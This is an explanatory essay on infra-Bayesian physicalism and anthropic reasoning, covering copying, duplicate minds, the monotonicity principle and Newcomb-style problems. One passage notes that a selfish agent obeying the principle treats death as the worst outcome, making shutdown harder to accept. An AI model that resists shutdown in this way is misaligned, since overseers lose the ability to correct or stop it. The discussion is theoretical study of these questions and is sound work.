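The theories lead to different choices in the Wigner's friend puzzle. The friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the friend thinks her measurement collapsed the state, she may expect Wigner to get either of two results, although quantum mechanics applied to the whole laboratory predicts one of them with certainty. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works out a case in which the friend wants Wigner not to get a particular result. An IBP agent in her place chooses the policy that is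 best if there is no collapse.

### Gaps in the mathematics

Kosoy and Appel developed the theory for finite lists of programs, finite sets of physical states and a fixed number of steps. In this finite theory, small changes to a hypothesis always cause small changes to its bridge transform. This can fail for infinite sets, where a tiny physical difference can determine whether a program is running. Suppose a lamp has a brightness of 0.5 if *G* stops and 0.5 + ε if it drives. For any positive ε, however small, the brightness reveals *G*'s output, so *G* is certainly running. When ε is 0, the brightness is the same either way, so *G* may not be running. Kosoy has since proposed a mathematical structure for infinite lists of programs.

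The theory also had no learning guarantees, though Kosoy told Filan that simple ones should be provable. For example, if the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in without losing anything, it should do as well as if it had known from the start.

The definition of the bridge transform is also open to some doubt. Condition 2 considers every function from computational universes to computational universes, including ones that arbitrarily change the outputs of unrelated programs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* remarks that this "doesn't feel fully principled". Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. For example, if α replaces the physical state and the agent applies the transform again, the agent learns nothing new about which programs are running. This supports the definition, but other definitions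 might have the same properties, and nobody has shown that this one is the only reasonable choice.

### Whether it is objective which programs are running

The bridge transform starts from an agent's beliefs, even though IBP is supposed to describe the world without giving any observer a special place. Suppose one robot has proved that a certain digit of π is 7, and another robot hasn't. Every hypothesis the first robot considers gives 7 as the output of the program that calculates this digit. The transform never puts an output into α if the hypothesis rules it out, so the first robot, unlike the second, counts the program as running in every possible world, even one that contains nothing but an apricot.

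Kosoy and Appel offer a partial answer. The first robot is part of the physical world, so once it has learned the digit, the digit is recorded in the world. A second robot that knows the first is a rational physicalist must agree that the program is running if the first has learned the digit. This is a good answer for worlds that contain the first robot, but it doesn't help with the apricot, where there is no robot to remember the digit.

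Two robots can reach different but compatible conclusions about whether *G* is running. One may describe the world in terms of brake lights and conclude that *G* is running with a probability of at least 60%, while another also considers the current in the motor and concludes that *G* is certainly running. The first robot set only a lower limit, and the second robot's conclusion is within it.

Kosoy hopes to prove a more general result, similar to the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start with the same prior can't knowingly keep disagreeing about the probability of an event. Cartesian agents don't start with the same prior, since each one's prior is about its own percepts. Kosoy told Filan that physicalist agents in the same universe might satisfy a theorem of this kind, because they don't privilege their own points of view. If so, attackers couldn't convince an AI that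 it was in their simulation unless the same evidence would also convince the AI's user.

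## Learning from experience while being copied

Copying can distort what an agent learns as well as its beliefs about where it is. Suppose 100 delivery robots each have a warning light with a 10% chance of flashing red, and engineers turn every robot that sees a red flash into ten robots with the same memories. About 10 robots see red and 90 don't. After the copying, about 100 robots remember a red flash and 90 don't, so a robot picked at random will probably remember an event that had only a 10% chance of happening.

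### Winning the lottery by copying oneself

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, describes a program that seems able to exploit this effect. It buys a ticket in a lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw is a quantum event, so if the many-worlds interpretation is right, the ticket wins in some branch. The program then follows a plan:

1. It suspends itself just before the draw.
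2. If the ticket loses, the computer restarts the program as usual.
3. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies and runs them for ten seconds, long enough for them to see that they have won.
4. The computer suspends the copies, merges them and starts the result. To merge two copies, it compares them bit by bit, keeping one if they match and deleting the whole program if they don't.

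If a trillion copies count for a trillion times as much as one, as under SIA, the odds of waking up as a winner are 10⁻⁹ × 10¹², or about 1,000 to 1 in favor. A winner still remembers winning after the merger, so the program seems to have made itself almost certain of winning by running ten extra seconds of computation.

Yudkowsky considers five responses and finds a drawback in each:

- **Accept that the plan works.** Agents could then steer their own futures into whichever branches they liked, and nobody else could detect it.
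- **Expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen.** This was Bostrom's suggestion. It breaks the ordinary rules of probability. If the chance of having won after five seconds is 99.9%, and winners stay winners, the chance after fifteen seconds can't be one in a billion.
- **Deny that anyone continues as the same person.** The program then has no future of its own to predict. But selfishness no longer makes sense either, since whoever hits the ground after you jump off a cliff is somebody else.
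- **Deny that extra copies add weight.** In a universe large enough to contain every possible experience at least once, Boltzmann brains would then count as much as ordinary observers. The plan might also still work if each copy saw a slightly different scene and forgot the difference before the merger.
- **Look to quantum mechanics for a rule.** Quantum branches divide a fixed total weight when they split and add it up again when they merge, so splitting gains nothing. But nobody knows how to apply such a rule to computers, where the number of processors can go up or down.

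In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, one reader pointed out that the program could skip the merger, spend the prize on computers and run all its copies in lockstep forever. In that case, Bostrom's answer gives no reason to expect a loss, because the number of copies never falls.

Other readers tried to replace expectations with bets. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), Stuart Armstrong asks whether he would give up a chocolate bar now so that one of his copies would get two if he won a lottery. With a one-in-a-million chance of winning and a trillion copies, he values the offer at 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ bars, so he refuses and concludes that he doesn't expect to win. But this calculation already divides the value of a bar by the number of copies. An agent that valued every copy's chocolate in full would give up as many as two million bars for a promise of two bars to each copy after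 a win. The bets measure how much an agent cares about its copies, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to know what he would see. In reply to a similar suggestion, he said that he could resolve to care only about the versions of himself that won, and would still wake up looking at the losing numbers.

Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem since 1997, concluded that agents which can copy and merge themselves shouldn't base decisions on probabilities of future experiences. Updateless decision theory doesn't use such probabilities, but Dai acknowledged that human preferences depend on them. Someone who expects to be tortured in an hour might want to make many copies that won't be tortured, and nobody can use the theory to work out whether this would help until the person's fear is translated into preferences about the world. Twelve years later, Dai knew of no significant progress.

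### Kosoy's population of robots

In October 2020 Kosoy proposed treating the trilemma as a problem about learning. Kosoy's model contains a population of robots that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). Each robot remembers its own history and is in one of a finite number of states. A robot's state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, which may be several robots, each with its own state. Kosoy asks what a robot picked at random from a late population will have learned.

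The simplest example has two states, *s*₀ and *s*₁, and one action. A robot in *s*₀ moves to *s*₁, and a robot in *s*₁ becomes two robots, one in each state. The table starts with a single robot in *s*₀, and the states appear as 0 and 1.

| Step | Histories, one for each robot | Share whose third state is *s*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 01 | |
| 2 | 010, 011 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0101, 0110, 0111 | 2/3 |
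| 4 | 01010, 01011, 01101, 01110, 01111 | 3/5 |

The third state is already in the past at step 3, but the share of robots that remember it as *s*₁ has risen from 1/2 to 2/3 because the robot with history 011 has split again and the robot with history 010 has not.

No ordinary hypothesis can match the population at both step 2 and step 3, because any probability distribution over histories must give 011 the same probability as 0110 and 0111 together. That probability would have to be 1/2 to match step 2 and 2/3 to match step 3. An engineer who watches the whole population can calculate every share, but the problem remains for a robot that models its surroundings as a Cartesian environment, which supplies one sequence of percepts with fixed probabilities.

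### Where the shares settle

The shares in the example do settle down. They continue 5/8, 8/13 and so on, approaching about 0.618. For any fixed chain with finitely many states, in which every state can eventually lead to every other, Kosoy gives the limiting probability that a robot's history goes from state *s* to state *t*:

$$S(t\mid s)=\frac{E(t\mid s)\,\eta_t}{\sum_{t'}E(t'\mid s)\,\eta_{t'}}$$

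Here *E*(*t* | *s*) is the average number of robots in state *t* that one robot in state *s* produces in a step. The weight η*ₜ* measures how many descendants a robot in state *t* has in the long run, relative to robots in other states. The formula therefore counts each immediate successor in proportion to its eventual descendants. The weights solve

$$\sum_t E(t\mid s)\,\eta_t=\lambda\,\eta_s$$

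where λ is the factor by which the population grows at each step. In the example, λ is about 1.618, and the weights are 1 for *s*₀ and 1.618 for *s*₁. A robot in *s*₁ produces one of each, so the apparent probability of staying in *s*₁ is 1.618/2.618, or about 0.618.

Biologists see the same effect when they trace the ancestors of living organisms. In *Supercritical multitype branching processes*, Georgii and Baake prove a version for growing populations in continuous time. If the population survives, the ancestry of all but a negligible fraction of individuals alive at late times follows a chain of the same form as Kosoy's. *Critical multitype branching* (2025) derives the corresponding proportions of ancestral types for surviving populations whose expected growth rate is zero.

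A robot in a fixed chain can therefore use an ordinary hypothesis that becomes accurate in the long run. When Kosoy first gave the two-state example, it was still unclear whether such probabilities generally converge fast enough for robots to learn them.

### When later actions change the apparent odds

The ordinary hypothesis fails once the robots can choose their actions. Kosoy's second example has the same two states and three actions:

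- Action *a* turns a robot in *s*₀ into two robots in *s*₀ and leaves a robot in *s*₁ alone.
- Action *b* turns a robot in *s*₁ into two robots in *s*₁ and leaves a robot in *s*₀ alone.
- Action *c* makes no copies and puts the robot in either state with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.

Suppose that 100 robots take action *c*, and half of them land in each state.

| What the robots do | Remember landing in *s*₀ | Remember landing in *s*₁ | Share for *s*₀ |
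|---|---|---|---|
| *c* only | 50 | 50 | 1/2 |
| *c*, then *a* | 100 | 50 | 2/3 |
| *c*, then *b* | 50 | 100 | 1/3 |

If the robots repeat *c* and *a* forever, a typical robot remembers landing in *s*₀ two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third if they repeat *c* and *b*. The coin is the same in both cases, and the robots choose between *a* and *b* only after it has landed.

In a Cartesian environment, the probability of a percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. The robots' memories break this rule. To a typical robot, a predictor seems to have read its program and biased the coin to suit its next action. Kosoy therefore compares the example to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides whether to fill a box by forecasting the agent's choice.

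### Replacing the predictor with a set of environments

Infra-Bayesian agents can represent a predictor with a credal set. Kosoy's construction uses an imaginary adversary called Murphy, who wants the robot's reward to be as low as possible:

1. Murphy chooses a time *n* and guesses the robots' policy up to that time.
2. A simulation runs the population under the guessed policy until time *n*, and one robot's history is drawn from it at random.
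3. The real robot receives the observations in that history, one by one.
4. If the robot ever takes a different action from the one in the history, it enters Nirvana, which here means the highest possible reward at every later step. It also enters Nirvana after time *n*.

Each choice of a time and a policy gives an ordinary environment, because the observations no longer depend on what the robot does later. The hypothesis is the set of all these environments. If the robot's policy is to repeat *c* and *a*, and Murphy guesses *c* and *b*, the robot goes to Nirvana at its second action. Murphy does better by guessing the policy correctly, in which case the robot sees *s*₀ two-thirds of the time.

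Nirvana keeps each member of the set an ordinary environment, so the agent can use the same worst-case rule for predictors as for any other Knightian uncertainty. This is an advantage over deleting the cases in which the guess is wrong, though deletion might seem simpler and less artificial.

The size of the reward in Nirvana matters. *belief functions and decision theory* makes it infinite and warns that a reward of 1 per step, which Kosoy uses here, can fail to rule out wrong guesses when the predicted situation is very unlikely or far in the future. Suppose the robot values each step at 99% of the one before, and Murphy wrongly guesses that robots whose first toss was *s*₁ will copy themselves many times at step 1,000. This guess makes *s*₁ look very likely on the first toss. The robot reaches Nirvana only at step 1,000, when all the remaining rewards together are worth about 0.004% of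 the total, so Murphy can distort an early observation while giving the robot almost no extra reward.

### Whether one has to choose a way of counting

Kosoy concludes that an agent's theory of knowledge doesn't have to specify a single method of counting minds. Different methods are like frames of reference in physics, and an agent can be rational in all of them at once.

Two methods of counting the robots that repeat *c* and *a* make this easier to understand. The first counts every robot equally. The second gives the original robot a weight of 1 and divides a robot's weight equally between its successors when it splits, as in quantum branching. After 1,000 tosses, nearly all robots remember about 667 results of *s*₀, but nearly all the weight under the second method belongs to robots that remember about 500. Because these two groups have different histories, a single learning rule can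 lead the first to expect *s*₀ two-thirds of the time and the second to expect it half the time. The rule can therefore serve the typical robot well under both methods.

On this view, the lottery plan works if we ask about the average copy and fails if copies share a fixed weight. There is no single answer to what someone about to be copied will see. Kosoy's basic model also leaves out merging and memory loss, so it covers the version in which the copies run in lockstep but not Yudkowsky's original plan. Kosoy has only outlined an extension in which robots may have false or missing memories.

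Several steps of the argument are conjectures. Kosoy assumes that robots can learn the hypothesis built from Murphy's guesses, and infers that the average robot in a late population would then do nearly as well as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy expects this to be the best average result any policy could achieve, but hasn't verified it. The extension to other ways of weighting the robots is also unproved. Kosoy considers it very probable, but hasn't proved, that ordinary Bayesian agents can't learn such environments.

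### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on Newcomb's problem and several "bandits" (choices between slot-machine arms with uncertain payouts), but did not test copying.

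Aryal and colleagues first checked that, without Knightian uncertainty, the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one in four ordinary bandits. In the next test, the chance of a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. In the worst case, it beats Bayesian agents whose priors are concentrated on a single corner of the permitted range, but the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

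The most informative test is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that it is, and act either greedily or on a randomly drawn hypothesis (Thompson sampling). Regret is how much less reward an agent expects to get than it would by following the best policy for the true world.

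| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Bayesian's prior for risky | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
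| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only over Bayesians whose prior is badly wrong. It does no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about 100 times as high, because it guards against a danger that is rare there.

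In the version of Newcomb's problem that Aryal and colleagues use, an open box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α on average, and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. Taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switches at that point, as it should. This shows that the agent can choose well when a predictor is involved. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, whereas Kosoy's robots would have to learn from their memories that their later actions affect the apparent odds.

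Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems in which the environment has no changing state, and their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, prove a better bound for a special class of bandits, using a less demanding definition of regret. Each hypothesis gives a credal set for every arm, and an adversary may choose any distribution in the true hypothesis's set. They measure regret against someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. They also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve them efficiently unless P equals NP.

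## Whether a second copy adds value

An agent can know how many copies of it are running and still not know how much each one matters. Suppose a computer simulates Ada spending a happy afternoon in a virtual garden. The engineers offer to run the same afternoon on a second computer at the same time, with the same inputs and sequence of states. Ada knows everything about the arrangement, but she still has to decide whether the second run is worth anything.

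The decision would be easier if the two runs differed, but a second run of Ada's afternoon would contain nothing that the first doesn't. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses a case in which the copies' lives would differ, Derek Parfit's story of a machine that destroys a person while scanning them and then builds two replicas in different places. Parfit noted that the two later lives together would be twice as long as the rest of the original life, and allowed that this might be a reason to prefer duplication to ordinary survival.

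### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in the same conscious state. He calls the two possible answers Duplication, on which there are two experiences that feel exactly alike, and Unification, on which there is one experience that both brains produce. He leaves aside whether there would be two people.

Bostrom favours Duplication, mainly because of what Unification implies about pain. Under Unification, copying a brain that is in agony adds no pain, so pain is no reason to avoid making the copy. Torture would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, chance processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

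Bostrom also argues that Unification would make observations useless as evidence in such a universe. If the cosmic background radiation is really 2.7 K, nearly everyone who measures it gets 2.7 K, but a few deceived observers get 3.1 K. The first group has far more experiences than the second under Duplication, but Unification counts each exact experience once, and there are presumably as many ways to experience a reading of 3.1 K as one of 2.7 K. He also finds it odd that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state new to the universe, and stop at 10:34.

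These arguments don't all support the same conclusion about value. An agent could count every run when estimating a temperature but count each distinct experience only once when deciding what to create. This is consistent, though Bostrom would probably find it unnatural because he treats both questions as depending on how many experiences there are. Ada could also accept Duplication without concluding that a second copy adds value. She may agree that there would be two happy afternoons but care only about variety.

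On an internet mailing list, Bruno called the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". In his view, ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are relatively rare and others common. This reply depends on a measure of how common a history is, which Unification alone doesn't supply. Infinity is also a problem for Duplication, because if infinitely many people already feel a certain pain, one more leaves the total infinite.

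The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines that you and your duplicate are unconscious while someone swaps small pieces of your bodies until all of them have been exchanged. You don't seem to move at any stage, yet by the end you and the duplicate seem to have switched positions. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that each body can have its own experience at every stage, whatever the story implies about persons.

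According to Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, Zuboff also compares an experience to a novel, which remains a single work however many copies exist. The comparison illustrates Unification well but is a weak argument for it, because pain may be more like a reading of a novel than the novel itself, and there are two readings when two people read the same novel.

### Splitting a computer down the middle

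If Duplication is true, there must be some point at which one experience becomes two. Bostrom looks for it by dividing a computer that runs a conscious program. He starts with a single copper wire:

1. Signals pass along the wire.
2. We imagine a plane running along the length of the wire, dividing it in half. No current happens to cross the plane.
3. Somebody inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
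4. Somebody cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Dividing every memory register and logic gate in the same way would leave two complete computers. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and step 4 only moves apart two systems that already work independently, so Bostrom places the duplication at step 3. Before that step, current blocked in the upper half would have crossed into the lower half. Afterwards it couldn't, so each half would respond separately to its own inputs. The actual currents are the same before and after, so the duplication depends on what would have happened, as with the rock that seems to run every automaton.

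The engineers could also insert the insulation gradually. Suppose they double each gate but join the outputs again before the next gate. Bostrom thinks this adds no experience, because a single gate is too simple to produce any. As they lengthen the separate stretches, a stretch eventually becomes large enough to produce some experience by itself, and from then on that part of the experience exists twice.

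The insulation might instead be present everywhere but leak at random. By luck, it could block every signal for a whole afternoon. Bostrom is reluctant to say that such luck is enough for two full experiences, because running a program seems to require some reliability, and reliability comes in degrees.

The same difficulty affects a single computer with unreliable parts, so rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid it. Suppose each gate gives the right output with probability 0.99. A run of a million operations without errors is possible, with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. A perfectly reliable computer that goes through those states is running the program, but a computer whose gates are pure noise is not, even if it goes through the same states. Bostrom finds a sharp boundary between them implausible and suggests that the quantity of experience varies smoothly, so that a computer might produce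 0.85 of an experience. A pain reduced to 0.3 units would feel the same to the person, and there would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has it than when two do. One could instead say that such cases have no definite answer, but Bostrom thinks fractions could make the concept of a mind more precise.

*Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* discusses a case much like Christiano's split computer. It suggests that two thin computers hold twice as much experience as one, because the correct bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem are proportional to the number of thin computers. But those bets are correct only if the winnings of all the copies count, and Ada is trying to work out whether they should.

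### Many conversations on the same chips

Commercial AI systems make it harder to decide what counts as a separate run, because clusters of graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel, often interweave the calculations for many chat responses. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) draws on debates about personal identity to set out two positions on what follows if the calculations for one response would be conscious in isolation. One is that a cluster could contain many interwoven minds, and the other is that it could contain at most one. Shiller regards both as coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

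Bostrom's test seems to favour many minds, at least if changing one user's message would leave the other responses unchanged. The conversations would then be independent, like the two halves of the wire after step 3, although they share hardware. A stricter test might require separate hardware. Shiller calls an algorithm "enbrained" if particular components are dedicated to its steps and belong mainly to one computational system. A circuit built only to compute a certain hash function, which turns data into a short code, meets this condition, but interwoven chat responses apparently don't.

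### Counting each computation once

In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), value depends on which computations are running, not on how many times each one runs. If Ada's afternoon is already running, another identical run doesn't change the value, and neither does any of Bostrom's four steps. Kosoy allows one indirect exception, when two copies both take part in a larger computation that has value of its own. For example, a simulation of Ada meeting her double would be a different program from a simulation of Ada alone.

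IBP therefore agrees with Unification about value, and Bostrom's objections apply to it. An IBP agent has no direct reason to avoid a second, identical run of a painful program. It is also indifferent to universes where every computation runs anyway. This indifference helped with Boltzmann brains, but it is a drawback here because, if Bostrom is right, our universe may well be such a universe.

In the 2021 version of IBP, running more computations can never make things worse for given outputs. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It follows from the original bridge transform, which can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 2 if nothing is running and 8 if a miserable program is. The agent can't rule out that the miserable program is running somewhere, and it plans for the worst case, so it behaves exactly as if an empty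 world had a loss of 8. Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function can be replaced in this way by one that obeys the principle, without changing any expected loss.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. Leaving aside partial cases, the world may be running neither experience, either one or both. The loss *L* must satisfy four inequalities:

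$$\begin{aligned}L(\text{neither})&\ge L(\text{red}) &\qquad L(\text{neither})&\ge L(\text{green})\\ L(\text{red})&\ge L(\text{both}) &\qquad L(\text{green})&\ge L(\text{both})\end{aligned}$$

Losses of 10 for neither room, 6 for red alone, 3 for green alone and 3 for both would satisfy all four. The agent may prefer green to red or red to green, but it can't prefer neither room to red alone, even if the red room is a torture chamber. It also can't prefer green alone to both.

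### The best-off copy

Kosoy and Appel propose a specific loss for a selfish agent. Let *X* be the set of histories that copies of the agent actually experience, and let *L*(*d*) be the loss of a complete history *d*, one that lasts until the final step. The agent's loss is

$$\min_{h\in X}\;\max_{d\text{ extends }h} L(d)$$

The agent assumes the worst possible continuation of each history in *X*. It then takes the lowest of the resulting losses, which is the loss of its best-off copy.

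Suppose the delivery robot has ten parcels to deliver in a day, and its loss is the number it fails to deliver. One copy finishes the day with four failures. Another has failed once and has five parcels left when the engineers switch it off for good. In the worst continuation it would have delivered none of those five, so its loss is 6. The agent's loss is 4, the lower of the two. If the second copy were the only one, the agent's loss would be 6, even though that copy had done well until it stopped. Adding a third copy that delivered none of its ten parcels would not change the agent's loss.

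A copy that dies therefore gets the loss of the worst life it could still have had. Kosoy and Appel call the rule of taking the best-off copy somewhat arbitrary. But whatever rule it uses, a selfish agent that obeys the monotonicity principle must treat death as the worst outcome and can't be harmed by having more copies. They point out that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept shutdown. An agent that cares about the world must likewise treat the destruction of everything that matters as the worst outcome, and can never treat the creation of another, unconnected world as bad.

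### Lives worse than nothing

People can imagine lives, and whole worlds, so bad that they would prefer nothing to them. The theory conflicts with this preference, which Kosoy later called the strongest objection to it. In the original paper, Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

One suggestion is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. A theory of human values might then have to describe Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with extra rules about which copy a person will experience being. This would explain why people violate the principle, but it wouldn't help an IBP agent that is supposed to share their values.

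The second possibility is that the mathematics is wrong. Kosoy and Appel knew of an easy way to remove the principle but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

The third response is that nobody can be certain what death is like, because an agent facing death has never died before. Suppose death has a loss of 10, the worst possible, and a life of torture has a loss of 9. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance of an afterlife with a loss of 2, dying has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so the agent prefers death to a life of torture. This could explain some choices, but someone can want a suffering animal to die painlessly without hoping for an afterlife.

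Finally, one could accept the principle and its consequences, including that adding a world full of torture to an otherwise unchanged universe never makes things worse.

### The conservative bridge transform

A revision from April 2025, with mathematics by Kosoy, takes up the second response. It renames the original operation the liberal bridge transform and adds a conservative one. The liberal transform includes every verdict about what is running that is consistent with the agent's beliefs. The conservative transform starts with only the least committal of these verdicts, those that can't be changed to leave more open about the programs' outputs. It then adds the variations and mixtures needed to make a valid belief.

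In the brake light example, the liberal transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.4 that the robot's program is not running, while every full probability distribution that the conservative transform keeps sets it at exactly 0.4. If the world contains only a rock, and the rock would be the same whatever the program's output, the agent can be certain that the program isn't running. An empty world no longer has to be as bad as a miserable one. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about more than the best-off one, for example by minimising the average loss over its different histories, though exact copies still count only once.

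The drawback is that learning more can add possibilities. The revision includes a counterexample with one program, whose output is 1 or 2, and a physical world with only one possible state.

| Belief about the output | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Either 1 or 2, with complete uncertainty | Running or not running, with either output | Not running, with either output |
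| Certainly 1 | Running, with output 1 | Running, with output 1 |

The second belief is more specific than the first, so it should only remove possibilities, as it does under the liberal transform. Under the conservative transform, however, "running, with output 1" becomes a possibility only after the agent is certain of the output. An agent that proves a theorem could therefore go from being sure that a computation isn't running to being sure that it is, even though its description of the physical world hasn't changed. Nobody has shown how much this harms learning, because there is still no learning theory for physicalist agents.

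### What each view tells Ada

Suppose a happy afternoon is worth 10 points, a miserable one is worth −10, and values add up across experiences. The table compares an offer to run an identical second copy of Ada's afternoon with an offer to run a different, miserable afternoon alongside hers.

| View | Identical happy run | Different, miserable run |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | +10 | −10 |
| Unification | 0 | −10 |
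| Description-length weights, directions equally long | +10 | −10 |
| Description-length weights, directions 10 bits longer | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| IBP (2021), best-off copy | 0 | 0 |
| IBP (2025) | 0 | Can be negative, depending on the loss function |

If copies are weighted by description length, as in UDASSA, the value of a second copy depends on the length of the description needed to locate the second computer. If that description is shorter than the one for the first computer, the second run could be worth more than the original.

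On any of these views, Ada might accept the second run if her first computer is likely to fail. The second would then continue her afternoon after the first had stopped, and those later hours would be computed only because she had agreed to the second run.

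## Choosing when the same choice is made in several places

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the open box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because nothing the person does now can change what is in the closed box.

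That causal argument assumes that the person chooses after the predictor has finished. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too, and it can't tell that it isn't the original. Its choice does affect what is in the closed box, because the predictor fills the box based on that choice.

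### A predictor that runs the chooser

Neal gives the chooser a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. The table shows what a causal reasoner with that credence expects the real person to receive. For example, you might take both boxes while your counterpart takes only the closed one. If you are the real person, you get $1,001,000. If you are the simulation, the real person gets nothing, because your choice left the closed box empty.

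| What the other one does | You take one box | You take both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $499,500 |
| Takes both | $500,500 | $1,000 | $499,500 |

Taking one box is better by $499,500 in both rows, so causal decision theory recommends it. One box is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so the exact credence hardly matters. An evidential reasoner makes the same choice but expects to gain nearly $999,000 if the predictor is almost perfect, because it also counts the other instance's choice, which will probably match its own.

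The argument works only if the simulation cares what the real person receives. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off once it has chosen, so it will never spend the money. If the chooser wouldn't care about the real person if they turned out to be the simulation, only the case in which they are real matters, and causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and can't rule out being that person. He also doubts that it is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone whose concern for "me" was that narrow would have no reason to care about their own future. This second argument is weaker, because people do seem able to care about their future selves without caring about a duplicate. The delivery robot's program easily meets the argument's condition,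 provided that its goal is to get parcels delivered, whichever run delivers them.

The predictor must also give the simulation the same experiences as the real person. A chooser who could tell the two situations apart would take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, and the real person would collect $1,001,000.

Neal defends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics about similar people, because the chooser's deliberation then has no effect on what the closed box contains. He notes that an AI on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to simulate than a human, since the predictor could copy its state exactly. He leaves open whether an AI should make the same choice as a human.

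A simulating predictor may also be unreliable. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers one that is right 75% of the time. It could toss a coin, then fill the box at random if the coin lands heads and simulate the chooser if it lands tails. The chooser is then in Sleeping Beauty's position, with one run after heads and two after tails, the simulation and the real choice. A thirder, whose credence in heads is 1/3, has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, while a halfer, whose credence in heads is 1/2, has a credence of 1/4.

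Causal thirders and causal halfers choose differently if the open box holds $400,000. People who take one box average $750,000, and people who take both average $650,000. A causal thirder compares a 1/3 chance of causing a gain of $1 million with a 2/3 chance of giving up $400,000, and takes one box. A causal halfer puts the chances of those same outcomes at 1/4 and 3/4, and takes both boxes.

### The absent-minded driver

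*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver leaving a bar who must take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and continuing past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver won't remember whether they have already passed one.

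Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. A driver who continues with probability *p* at each exit gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

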